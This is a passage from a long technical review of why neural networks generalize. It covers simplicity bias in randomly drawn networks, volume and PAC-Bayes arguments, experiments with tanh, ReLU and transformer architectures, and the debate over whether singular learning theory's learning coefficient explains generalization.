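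Berchenko proves less about generalization in neural networks. One theorem shows that if the random weights are small enough, signals die out as they pass through many layers, and inputs near zero all lead to nearly the same output. This is a bias towards simplicity, but people rarely want to learn a constant function, and Berchenko notes that the theorem doesn't address learning. Another theorem does, but it makes the strong assumptions that there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, that the examples are at right angles to one another, and that many early layers act linearly on the inputs. Under these assumptions, a network found by guess and check gives a new input the same output as one of the training examples, and is more likely to match an example that is similar to the input.

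Buzaglo and colleagues prove a guarantee for more ordinary networks. They assume that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the correct labels. They draw each weight of the student, a wider network of the same depth, uniformly at random from a fixed set of values that includes zero. The activation function must return zero when its input is zero.

Suppose a student network has 1,000 inputs, one layer of 1,000 hidden neurons and no bias terms. It has 1,001,000 weights, each of which takes one of four values (two bits). Suppose also that the teacher needs only 10 hidden neurons. The student computes the same function as the teacher if 10 of its neurons have the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 11,000 weights. The remaining 990,000, which lead into those 990 neurons, can take any values, so the teacher's function has a mass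 of at least 2^−22,000.

Write p for the mass of the teacher's function. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that a student drawn at random from those that fit the data has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds

[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

For an error of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, the student needs about 153,000 training examples, or one for every six or seven weights. A standard bound that counts all of the student's weights would require about 14 million. Doubling the student's width fixes only 1,000 more weights and raises the 153,000 figure by 9 percent.

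Deeper networks need more examples, because each neuron that copies one of the teacher's must also give zero weight to every surplus neuron in the layer below. The number of examples needed is then very roughly the geometric mean of the teacher's size and the student's. Fewer are needed if each neuron has its own scale factor, as in several common normalization methods, because setting that one number to zero turns off the neuron. Buzaglo and colleagues also treat continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, but they must assume that the training examples are at least a certain distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. When they tested this on random Gaussian inputs, the distances were so small that the result was no better than the one for discrete weights.

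The same work shows that, given enough examples, only an exponentially small share of the parameters that fit the data predict badly. This proves the volume hypothesis for targets that a narrow network can compute. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) puts both guarantees in a single framework. Guess and check tries about 1/p functions before it stops, so it effectively chooses from a class of that size, however many functions the network can express. The paper treats the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than an explanation in its own right, because whether a function generalizes depends on the target as well as the network.

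Nobody knows how narrow a teacher could be for real data, so Buzaglo and colleagues work backwards from the performance of standard networks on ImageNet. ResNet18 has a test error of about 30 percent. For their bound to account for that error, there would have to be a teacher one-eighth as wide, with about 241,000 parameters. They can't check directly whether such a teacher exists, because standard training may fail to find it even if it does.

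## What randomly drawn networks compute

The coding argument limits the mass of complex functions, but it doesn't show that networks give simple functions more mass than others. The most direct way to find out is to draw parameters at random many times and count how often each function turns up.

### Counting Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for the functions of seven binary digits. Their network has two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, and they checked that it can express almost all of these functions. They drew its parameters from several distributions, up to ten billion times.

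Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws, whereas if every function had the same mass, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The measured probabilities covered as wide a range as the number of draws allowed, and the choice of distribution made little difference. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, a form of Zipf's law, the most common function fills about 1.1 percent of parameter space and the rarest about 3 × 10^38 times less. Their estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude comes from this formula.

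Most of that range is extrapolated. Ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability much below 10^−10, so the measured probabilities span about eight orders of magnitude. If the formula holds over the whole range, only about 100 million functions would appear at least once on average in ten billion draws. Together they would fill about a fifth of parameter space, and functions too rare to measure individually would fill the rest.

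To see whether the common functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and applied a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm cuts the string into words that haven't occurred earlier in it, so a repetitive string produces few words. Each word counts for seven bits, and the total is averaged over reading the string forward and backward. In a sample of 100 million draws, every function with a high probability had a low complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, and with two measures of how easily a change in the input changes the output. A function can be regular by one of these measures and irregular by another, and the Lempel-Ziv figure also depends on the arbitrary order in which the inputs are listed.

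For more than a few images, there are too many possible sets of labels to estimate their probabilities by counting how often each appears in random draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew 250 parameter settings for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded the labels that each gave to the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They then approximated the probability of each set of labels by treating the network as infinitely wide. The more probable sets had a lower critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the data. They could check the approximation against counts only for ten MNIST digits, which have 1,024 possible sets of labels. The frequencies in ten million draws agreed closely with the approximation.

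In these image experiments, random networks typically compute nothing useful. In the previous section, the PAC-Bayes bound for a convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits was 13.4 percent, and working backwards gives a P(U) of about 10^−620. If all sets of labels had equal mass, P(U) would be about 10^−3010. By this calculation, the prior favours the correct labels by a factor of more than 10^2000, but they are still far too improbable to appear in a random draw. For realistic tasks, the evidence for a large P(U) therefore depends on the approximation.

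### Turning the bias down

Networks might have a simplicity bias and generalize well without the bias causing the generalization. A test would vary the bias and check whether generalization changes. In ReLU networks, however, changing the distribution of the parameters barely changes the bias, and Mingard and colleagues call this the main weakness of the earlier work, including their own. They therefore switched to tanh networks.

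The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Small weights therefore keep each layer nearly linear. When the weights are large, each neuron behaves almost like a switch, and the network enters the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow. Mingard and colleagues used ten layers of 40 neurons, again with seven binary inputs, and increased the spread of the random weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. They drew 100 million networks at each setting.

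At σ_w = 1 the function prior looked like that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 it was much flatter, though still very uneven. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Because the average probability is only 3 × 10^−39, each of the simplest functions would still turn up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

The total mass at each level of complexity matters more. At σ_w = 1, the measured mass was nearly the same at every level, because the fall in P(f) cancelled the growth in the number of functions. This cancellation is sensitive to how fast P(f) falls. If P(f) fell by a factor of 2^0.9 per bit instead of 2, the functions with 128 bits of complexity would have about 7,000 times as much mass as the simplest ones. At σ_w = 8, the random networks almost always computed complex functions.

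Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of SGD that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. For each target function, they trained from 1,000 random starting points. When the target was simple, the networks that started at σ_w = 8 made far more errors on the other 64 inputs than those that started at σ_w = 1. The σ_w = 8 networks usually learned a function more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 networks usually learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets, as expected if the bias helps only when it suits the target.

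They also discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a set complexity. As they raised this limit above the target's complexity, the error grew steadily for a learner that chose uniformly among the functions that fit. It hardly changed for the σ_w = 1 networks, because training rarely reached complex functions.

Changing σ_w changes the starting point of training as well as the prior, so the extra errors might instead come from how SGD moves when the weights are large. Mingard and colleagues have a good answer to this for the small network, because they could predict the results without simulating any training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m, whatever the network. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions, then multiplied it by the fraction of random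 networks that compute functions at that level, which doesn't depend on the target.

The resulting distribution reproduced the main features of what the trained networks had learned, at both values of σ_w and for several training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of the five made little difference. The method is crude because it ignores how the mass at each level is divided among its functions. Still, its success at both settings would be surprising if the difference between them arose mainly during training.

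Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose as they increased σ_w or added layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. Random networks with σ_w = 2 also had more complex decision boundaries on MNIST than those with σ_w = 1. The small network showed the same pattern, but Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the data's contribution for images, so these experiments don't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the starting point.

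### Which parts of a network produce the bias

If tanh networks can lose their simplicity bias, the bias can't be a property of neural networks in general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined which components produce it. They built random networks that take two numbers and return one, and evaluated each on a grid of points to get a greyscale image of its function. They measured the image's complexity by its average frequency in a Fourier decomposition (how quickly it varies from place to place), the average order of the polynomials needed to build it, and Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

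With ReLU, almost every random network computed a smooth, simple function, however deep the network and however large its weights. This is partly because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so doubling every weight in a network without bias terms scales up the output but doesn't change the function's shape. With tanh, which lacks this property, and with Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Smoother relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, behaved much like ReLU, though complexity rose slightly.

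Other components also affect complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size for every activation that Teney and colleagues tried. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width had no effect, which fits Valle Pérez and colleagues' claim that adding parameters should barely change P(f).

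Teney and colleagues also designed a network with no bias toward any frequency. Its parameters are the strengths and phases of a fixed set of sine waves, so random parameters produce a function that looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but the network is practically useless for prediction. Like a fully chaotic network, it is about as easy to describe as an ordinary one, yet it isn't biased toward simple functions.

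The bias at random initialization also predicted which tasks a trained network could learn. In one task, the input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on the remainder when their sum is divided by M. Smaller values of M make the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues multiplied the inputs to each activation by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for the harder versions. Some activations failed whatever the constant, so matching the overall complexity isn't enough.

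The research group EleutherAI tried to extend these findings with a different measure, the volume of nearby parameter settings that give almost the same outputs as a random starting point. If complex functions occupy less space, this volume should shrink as networks get deeper and their weights larger. It didn't shrink in tests with five activation functions and 100 random starts per design, and it didn't predict which networks would learn modular addition. These results don't contradict the complexity measurements in *Neural Redshift*, because P(f) adds up every region where a function occurs, not just the one around a starting point. But they do weaken the inference that a more complex random function has less volume around it.

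### Tasks where the bias hurts

The hard question for the volume account is why the bias suits real data. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) approached it in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning the activation function from data. They represented an activation as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a fresh network with that activation, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then compared the resulting networks with ReLU networks.

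On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of street-number photographs, the search brought very little improvement. When it started from ReLU, it found an activation very similar to GELU, which practitioners already use. But when the network had to output the class number for the same images as a quantity (3.0 for a three, say) rather than choose among ten classes, ReLU did clearly worse than the learned activations, and the better networks computed more complex functions. So whether a simplicity bias suits a task depends partly on how the answers are encoded, much as Sterkenburg and colleagues warned that simplicity depends on the language used to describe things.

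Ordinary ReLU networks also generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, such as electricity records. In such data, a small change in one column (the day of the week, for example) can change the answer abruptly. Learned activations closed the gap, although simple functions remained the best on some datasets. The advantage of learned activations over ReLU was larger on 22 tasks in modular arithmetic and similar operations. Networks using a single activation learned on all 22 averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, against 19.9 percent for ReLU.

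A simplicity bias can also make a network learn the wrong pattern. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 picture, either of which was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, so its accuracy was no better than chance when the digit was uninformative. Learned activation functions could shift the network towards the picture, but with enough training it again relied mainly on the digit.

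Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers arrived at ReLU by trial and error, largely on image tasks. Networks plausibly suit images partly because researchers kept the designs that worked well on them.

### Transformers

Most of this evidence comes from small, fully connected networks, while today's language models are transformers. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues had untrained copies of the language model GPT-2 generate sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), always taking the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible, and changing the activation function or the scale of the signals affected their complexity much as it does in simpler networks. But each sequence is only one output, so its complexity is weak evidence of how complex the whole function is.

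*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) has a result about volume itself that uses sensitivity, the number of digits in an input string that would each change the output if flipped alone. For PARITY, which reports whether the number of ones is even, flipping any digit changes the output, so a string of N digits has sensitivity N. For FIRST, which returns the first digit, every string has sensitivity 1. For MAJORITY, which reports whether ones outnumber zeros, most strings have sensitivity 0, because flipping one digit changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are close.

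They prove that, once inputs are long enough, a randomly drawn transformer almost surely has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings with sensitivity 0, where N is the input length, D is the transformer's width and L is its number of layers. With two layers of width 65, the minimum is N^11. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so the parameters that compute them at every length have zero volume. Roughly speaking, attention takes weighted averages over the whole input, and changing one digit of a long input rarely changes an average by much.

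FIRST is so simple that a program for it needs only a few characters, yet its share of parameter space vanishes. The coding bound allows simple functions to have very little mass, and FIRST is a proven example in transformers, the most widely used architecture. Transformers are better described as favouring insensitivity to small changes, which overlaps with having a short description but isn't the same thing.

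The theorem concerns a single setting of the parameters that must work at every input length with a fixed margin of confidence, so it doesn't determine volumes at any particular length. Practical transformers add a small term in layer normalization to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this term included, only constant functions work at all lengths, which rules out even MAJORITY. Yet transformers learned MAJORITY reliably in their experiments. They also found that random transformers had mostly low sensitivity at finite lengths, and that this persisted after training.

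A simplicity bias can be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites experiments on functions of a few binary digits in which transformers had such an extreme simplicity bias that researchers could construct noisy datasets they failed to learn.

### From random networks to trained ones

All these measurements describe networks before training, so they explain generalization only if training preserves the bias. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scale of the starting weights still matters after training. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with starting weights at 25 scales. With plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, every version fit at least 99.5 percent of the training data, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest.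 Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

The gap was 4.3 points with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The gap disappeared, and accuracy was 94.2 percent, with a standard well-tuned recipe for SGD that uses a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the pictures.

Das and colleagues conclude that a trained network's bias is the architecture's prior filtered by training. But their experiment may not have changed the prior over functions much. The networks use batch normalization, which rescales signals to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights by a constant should leave a random network's labels almost the same. If so, the drop of more than 26 points must come from how training proceeds when the weights start large. That makes the other reading of the chaotic-regime test more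 credible for images, since Mingard and colleagues also trained the networks in that test with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001.

It also makes the tuned recipe less of a problem for the volume account. If the scale didn't affect the volumes, a learner that chose functions by volume would give the same accuracy at every scale. Many other learners would too, so the result doesn't confirm the account.

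Another experiment in *Neural Redshift* separates the effect of the starting point from that of the architecture more directly. Teney and colleagues took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from parameters that computed a complex one. Training still didn't end at a complex solution, which suggests that the bias comes from the parameter-function map and doesn't depend on starting from a typical random draw.

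Some traces of the particular draw survive training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained transformer strongly favours certain tokens, and that which ones depends on the random seed. These preferences can be used to distinguish two language models trained identically from different seeds. But they are traces of a single draw, whereas P(f) describes the average over all draws, so they don't show that the simplicity bias also survives.

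The prior may also matter less as networks learn features, that is, as their hidden layers come to respond to patterns useful for the task, such as edges or textures. The infinite-width approximation used to estimate P(U) leaves out feature learning, because in that limit the hidden layers barely change during training. Mingard and colleagues think that SGD probably enables feature learning, and that feature learning is likely important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

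## The argument that the learning coefficient cannot explain generalization

None of the experiments on random networks used the learning coefficient. In November 2023, Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that explaining generalization doesn't require the learning coefficient, and that the theorems about it couldn't explain generalization anyway. Several people who work on the theory replied. They ended up agreeing with Skalse on almost all of the mathematics but disagreeing about how much it matters.

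Skalse accepted Watanabe's proofs but objected to how people had popularized them. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, a research organization that applies the theory, had summarized it as a chain of equivalences: complex singularities mean fewer effective parameters, which mean simpler functions, which mean better generalization. Skalse disputed the step from fewer effective parameters to simpler functions.

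People still make strong claims of this kind. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said the theory answers some questions about why networks generalize as well as they do. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) goes further and attributes the failure of classical error bounds to networks being singular. But the best-known of these bounds fail because networks can fit random labels. They depend on how many different labelings a network can produce, so having many parameter settings for the same function doesn't loosen them.

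### The argument step by step

Skalse argues as follows:

1. To understand how a learner generalizes, we have to understand its inductive bias.
2. For a Bayesian learner with parameters, the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map together determine the inductive bias.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both the prior and the map.
4. So singular learning theory can't explain generalization.

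Hardly anyone disputes that generalizing from little data requires an inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which a preference for small models doesn't help. An unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11.

The natural guess is f(x) = x, which belongs to the class of functions a₁x + a₀ (with arithmetic modulo 19). But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits the three examples, and it returns 9 for 0. It belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have 361 members and two free parameters, so neither count gives a reason to choose the lines over this strange family of cubics. Ebtekar and colleagues add that past experience can't supply the original preference, because working out which preferences succeed is itself a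 learning problem.

The claim about Bayesian learners follows almost directly from the definition of the function prior. Mingard and colleagues used that prior to predict what their small networks would learn, without using λ. Skalse also points out that in practice, switching architectures changes the map and often changes generalization a lot, while switching optimizers usually affects generalization much less.

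The remaining claim is that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the map, and most of the replies concern it. The conditions of Watanabe's theorems aren't specific to neural networks. A model can meet all of them and still learn terribly from small datasets, so meeting them can't explain why networks learn well.

### A quartic with fifteen parameters

Skalse's example of such a model is

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

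Skalse considers a model that can express polynomials up to degree four. One parameter sets the coefficient of x⁴, a product of two parameters sets the coefficient of x³, and so on up to a product of five for the constant term. The only data point is an output of 1 at x = 1, which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. The theory would then favour the most complicated of the five functions, although the constant 1 is intuitively the best guess.

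(In the first version of the essay the data point was (0, 0) and the simple function was zero. Murfet pointed out that a great many settings also produce the zero function, and Skalse moved the point.)

A direct calculation shows that the claim about λ is wrong. Suppose first that the loss depends only on the output at x = 1. A setting is optimal when θ₁ plus the four products equals 1. We can solve this equation for θ₁ whatever the other parameters are, so the optimal settings form a smooth surface, and near it the loss grows quadratically with distance from the surface. Therefore λ = 1/2 and m = 1 everywhere on the surface, for all five functions.

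Now suppose the model is judged on all inputs, with each function in turn as the truth. The loss is near zero only when all five coefficients are close to their targets, and it behaves like the sum of their squared errors. No parameter affects more than one coefficient, so we can add up the coefficients' separate contributions to λ. If a coefficient's target is 1, the product of its parameters must stay near 1. This is one smooth equation, so it contributes 1/2. If the target is 0, the loss is like w₁²w₂², with one squared factor for each parameter in the product, and the contribution is also 1/2. The total is therefore 5/2 whether the true function is 1, x⁴, or any other quartic the model can express.

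Only the multiplicities differ. A product of k parameters with a target of 0 has multiplicity k, and each coefficient raises the power of the logarithm in V(t), which is m − 1, by one less than its multiplicity. For the target 1, the zero coefficients are products of one, two, three and four parameters, so m − 1 = 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and m = 7. For x⁴, they are products of two, three, four and five parameters, so m − 1 = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 and m = 11.

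Skalse's intuition about directions has some basis. If we set every parameter that can be zero to zero, there are 14 independent directions around x⁴ along which the function stays the same, and 13 around the constant 1. But we can't combine these directions freely. If all five parameters in the longest product move from zero by s, the loss rises only as s¹⁰. However, all five have to stay small to keep the loss that low, and 5/10 is the same 1/2 that one parameter with a loss of s² would give.

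The ten extra parameters don't reduce λ, since an ordinary quartic with five free coefficients also has λ = 5/2. Skalse's model is singular, but its leading complexity penalty is the same for every target, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes is also true of regular models.

The coarse volumes are very different. If each parameter is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a product of five lies within 0.001 of zero with probability 0.18, and a single parameter does so with probability 0.001. A typical random draw is therefore a polynomial with a sizeable x⁴ term and almost no constant term. The learner is biased towards x⁴ over 1, as Skalse says, but this bias comes from the function prior, since the two functions have the same λ.

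(In that range the constant term can reach 1 only at the corners, where every factor is 1 or −1. The calculation of λ assumes a wider range, such as −2 to 2.)

Skalse says that the example extends easily to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. Continuing the same pattern wouldn't quite work, because with products of one, two, three and more parameters, 500,000 parameters would give only about 1,000 coefficients, and 50,000 data points are plenty to determine those. We could instead have 100,000 coefficients with an average of five parameters each. Then λ would be 50,000 for every target, and λ/n would be 1, a large error by most standards. The formula isn't reliable with so few data points per parameter, but it doesn't predict that this learner will do well. For a low error, λ has to be small compared with n, and being singular doesn't guarantee that.

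### A model whose coefficient does favour the complex function

A smaller model makes the point that Skalse wanted to make:

f(x) = u³ + v·x⁴.

For the target 1, the optimum is u = 1 and v = 0. Near u = 1, the change in u³ is roughly proportional to the change in u, so the loss is approximately a sum of two squares, one for each parameter, and λ = 1. For the target x⁴, the optimum is u = 0 and v = 1. The constant term is u³, and its square, u⁶, contributes only 1/6 to λ. The parameter v contributes 1/2, so λ = 2/3. The more complicated function therefore has the lower learning coefficient, and a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss eventually falls as 0.67/n when the truth is x⁴ and as 1/n when it is the constant 1.

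If we cube v instead of u, the model becomes u + v³·x⁴ and the two values of λ swap. Both models have two parameters, and if those can be any real numbers, both express exactly the functions a + b·x⁴, each function at one parameter setting. The models differ only in how the parameters map to the functions. So no theorem that covers all singular models can imply that low λ goes with simple functions. In the discussion under the essay, Murfet had already granted that someone could build a learner in which refining a setting takes more bits near a simple function than near a complicated one.

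(This doesn't contradict the invariance that Lau and colleagues proved. Cubing a parameter isn't a smooth, invertible change of variables in their sense, because the cube root is infinitely steep at zero.)

The table shows the volume each model gives to x⁴ divided by the volume it gives to the constant 1, with all parameters uniform between −2 and 2. Every coefficient has to be within a given tolerance of its target.

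| Tolerance | Fifteen-parameter quartic | u³ + v·x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 120 | 300 |
| 0.000001 | 790 | 30,000 |

At the coarsest tolerance, the two models favour x⁴ about equally. As the tolerance shrinks, the ratio for the quartic model grows only as a power of the logarithm of the tolerance, because λ is the same for both targets. For the smaller model, it grows as a power of the tolerance itself.

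The preference matters most when there is little data. After a Bayesian update on the single data point (1, 1), the smaller model assigns a probability of 38 percent to functions whose coefficients are within 0.1 of those of x⁴, and 2.7 percent to functions equally close to the constant 1.

### Where the map enters the theory

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by the claim that the theory abstracts away from the parameter-function map. The learning coefficient λ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map. Skalse's example was meant to challenge the theory with a contrived map, but a contrived map could change λ only if λ depended on the map.

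Foré is right about the map. We calculated the values 1 and 2/3 above from the map, and a different map reversed them. Skalse is closer to right about the prior. The formal definition of λ includes the prior, but any smooth prior that is positive around the optimum gives the same value. We could put 99.9 percent of the prior close to the constant function without changing λ for any target, although the coarse volumes would change enormously.

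The premise needs rewording. Watanabe's theorems connect λ to prediction error for every map that meets their conditions, but they don't determine whether λ is low for the targets people care about. The theorems alone therefore can't explain why networks generalize, though they might when combined with facts about λ in actual networks.

Skalse also calls the theory's result on prediction error "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", arguing that it guarantees good generalization only relative to the learner's own prior. This isn't quite fair, because the result holds for each target that the model can represent, including those with low prior probability, and not just on average over targets drawn from the prior. In the model u³ + v·x⁴, the expected error falls as 1/n when the true function is the constant 1, even though that function has little prior volume. However, the theorem doesn't give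 the number of examples needed for the formula to become accurate, and an unfavourable prior can make that number large. This complaint is more serious, and it belongs with Skalse's objection that the theory concerns unlimited data, which I discuss in a later section.

Foré suggested retitling the essay to say that deep learning researchers want something the theory doesn't currently provide. Foré also thought that research on the map could count as part of singular learning theory, since networks are singular models whichever quantity one studies. That may be right, but then we can no longer tell from the name which explanation of generalization someone is defending.

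### How large models can generalize, and why networks do

Murfet's reply to Skalse relies on the two questions from the first section: how an overparameterized model *can* generalize, and why neural networks in particular usually *do*. Classical formulas such as the Bayesian information criterion make it seem surprising that an overparameterized model can generalize at all.

Skalse gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. If the network were a regular model, λ would be 250,000 and the formula λ/n would give an excess loss of 5. Guessing evenly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3. For an excess loss of 0.05, λ would have to be about 2,500, a hundredth of the regular value. Singular learning theory allows a value this low, but the general theory does not imply that λ is about 2,500 for pictures of digits.

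Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how good generalization is possible. Researchers would still need to show that the large-data limit is appropriate in practice, that Bayesian error corresponds to the test error of networks trained by SGD, and that Watanabe's condition on how much losses vary between examples holds in realistic cases. Murfet conceded that the theory currently offers no deep reason why networks in particular succeed, and judged its specific results about networks to be far from an answer. These were some older results on tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Miki Aoyagi's work on deep linear networks, in which λ stays bounded however many layers one adds.

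Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Skalse had never found the mere possibility of generalization very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian would give some probability to every computable model, and the number of parameters wouldn't matter much. The volume account also has its own explanation of how generalization is possible, so singular learning theory isn't the only one available even where it does best. The PAC-Bayes bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues depends on the total mass of the functions that fit and doesn't include the parameter count.

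Murfet and Skalse still differ on whether the theory has made the harder question easier. The expected error of a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior is roughly the lowest population loss plus (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation. Murfet argues that we can now ask why natural data give networks low values of these three quantities, and that this is progress because the formula is far from obvious. Skalse accepts that the reduction is relevant and nontrivial, but expects to get further by studying the map directly. Murfet says that approach seems reasonable.

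Murfet gave a more modest example of what the theory can do when Filan asked him about the essay in the 2024 interview. If we know two qualitatively different solutions to a problem and can estimate λ for each, we can predict which one will have more posterior probability, then test whether SGD is also more likely to find it. SGD did seem to match the posterior in a small network that Murfet's group had studied. This could be useful, but it requires knowing the two solutions in advance.

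Murfet also accepted that Skalse had a point about how people present the theory. Some participants at a meeting in Berkeley had believed that the theory settled the question of why networks generalize, and Murfet thought that misleading people about this did a disservice to the research.

### Whether only relative values matter

Hoogland objected that the quartic has the wrong kind of symmetry. We can always double θ₂ and halve θ₃, whatever function the model computes. Neural networks have symmetries like this too, but they also have symmetries that exist only for some functions. For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input consists of straight pieces joined at corners. If two neighbouring pieces line up, we can move the point where they join along the line, as far as the next corner, without changing the function. A function with fewer corners allows more of this movement.

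Hoogland concluded in the discussion of the essay that we should compare λ with the highest value that the same model allows. A symmetry present everywhere lowers λ for every function alike, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Similarly, changing the universal computer can shift Kolmogorov complexity by a constant. Hoogland offered what he called a "wild conjecture" that some increasing function would make the learning coefficients of different model classes agree up to a constant.

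The calculation for the quartic supports part of this. λ is 5/2 for every target, so relative to the maximum it makes no distinctions, and the quartic can't serve as a case of λ favouring complexity. (The symmetries aren't really the same everywhere, though. When a product is zero, the settings that produce it form crossing planes instead of a smooth curved surface, which is why the multiplicities differ.)

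Using relative values of λ still doesn't establish a general link between λ and simplicity. In the model u³ + v·x⁴, the constant function 1 has the highest λ that the model allows and x⁴ has a lower one. In u + v³·x⁴, the order is reversed, and no increasing function can turn one ordering into the other. Requiring the conjecture to hold only up to a constant could accommodate this difference, but as Skalse pointed out, λ has a minimum and a maximum within each model class, so a large enough constant makes the conjecture trivially true. Under the usual conditions, λ can't exceed d/2 in a model with d parameters. A constant matters less for Kolmogorov complexity because descriptions can be arbitrarily long, and a fixed shift is negligible relative to a long enough description.

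Hoogland then narrowed the claim to neural networks and agreed that we need to understand the parameter-function map, which determines the symmetries. He still thinks it is better to study the geometry of the loss, because many details of the map may not matter. Skalse thought it likely that simpler functions have more of these local symmetries in networks, but said that this depends on the parameterization. So both think the link probably holds in networks, though neither thinks it follows from the theory.

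### What "Occam's razor" means here

Skalse also criticized Liam Carroll's introduction to the theory, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Carroll starts from the Bayesian information criterion, where lower scores are better. In one example, the data come from a quadratic curve with added noise, and a straight line scores 63.09, a quadratic 62.80, a cubic 64.83 and a polynomial of degree fifteen 87.22. The degree-fifteen polynomial fits the data best, but its penalty outweighs the improvement.

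In a regular model the penalty λ log n is the same at every parameter setting, so a statistician has to compare several models to find the right complexity. In a singular model the penalty can vary from one region of parameter space to another. The posterior therefore trades accuracy against complexity within a single model, which Carroll calls a rigorous form of Occam's razor. Carroll says this is why networks can generalize well, then adds "...sort of". The caveat that follows is about whether SGD finds the regions that the posterior favours, not whether a region with low λ computes a simple function.

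In the later discussion, Carroll said that the title was ambiguous but that the alternative "can obey" would have obscured the main point. Almost nobody had heard of the theory at the time, so Carroll preferred to attract attention first and explain the details further down. Carroll also considered the quartic pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed with both points but thought that even "can" was too strong, because any razor-like behaviour has to come from facts about the prior and the map.

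Murfet defended the wording by saying that networks do obey Occam's razor if the free energy formula defines it. Skalse asked whether the quartic then obeys it too. It does by that definition, and so does u³ + v·x⁴, whose λ is lower for the complicated function. A learner that obeys the razor in this sense may still prefer x⁴ to a constant, so obeying it is no reason to expect good predictions from little data.

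The "simpler model" in Carroll's main example raises a further difficulty. Carroll considers two parameter settings that both match the true distribution exactly, and shows that the posterior favors the one with lower λ. But both settings then make the same predictions on the data distribution, so the razor applies here only to two ways of computing one function. The generalization puzzle is about functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere in the distribution.

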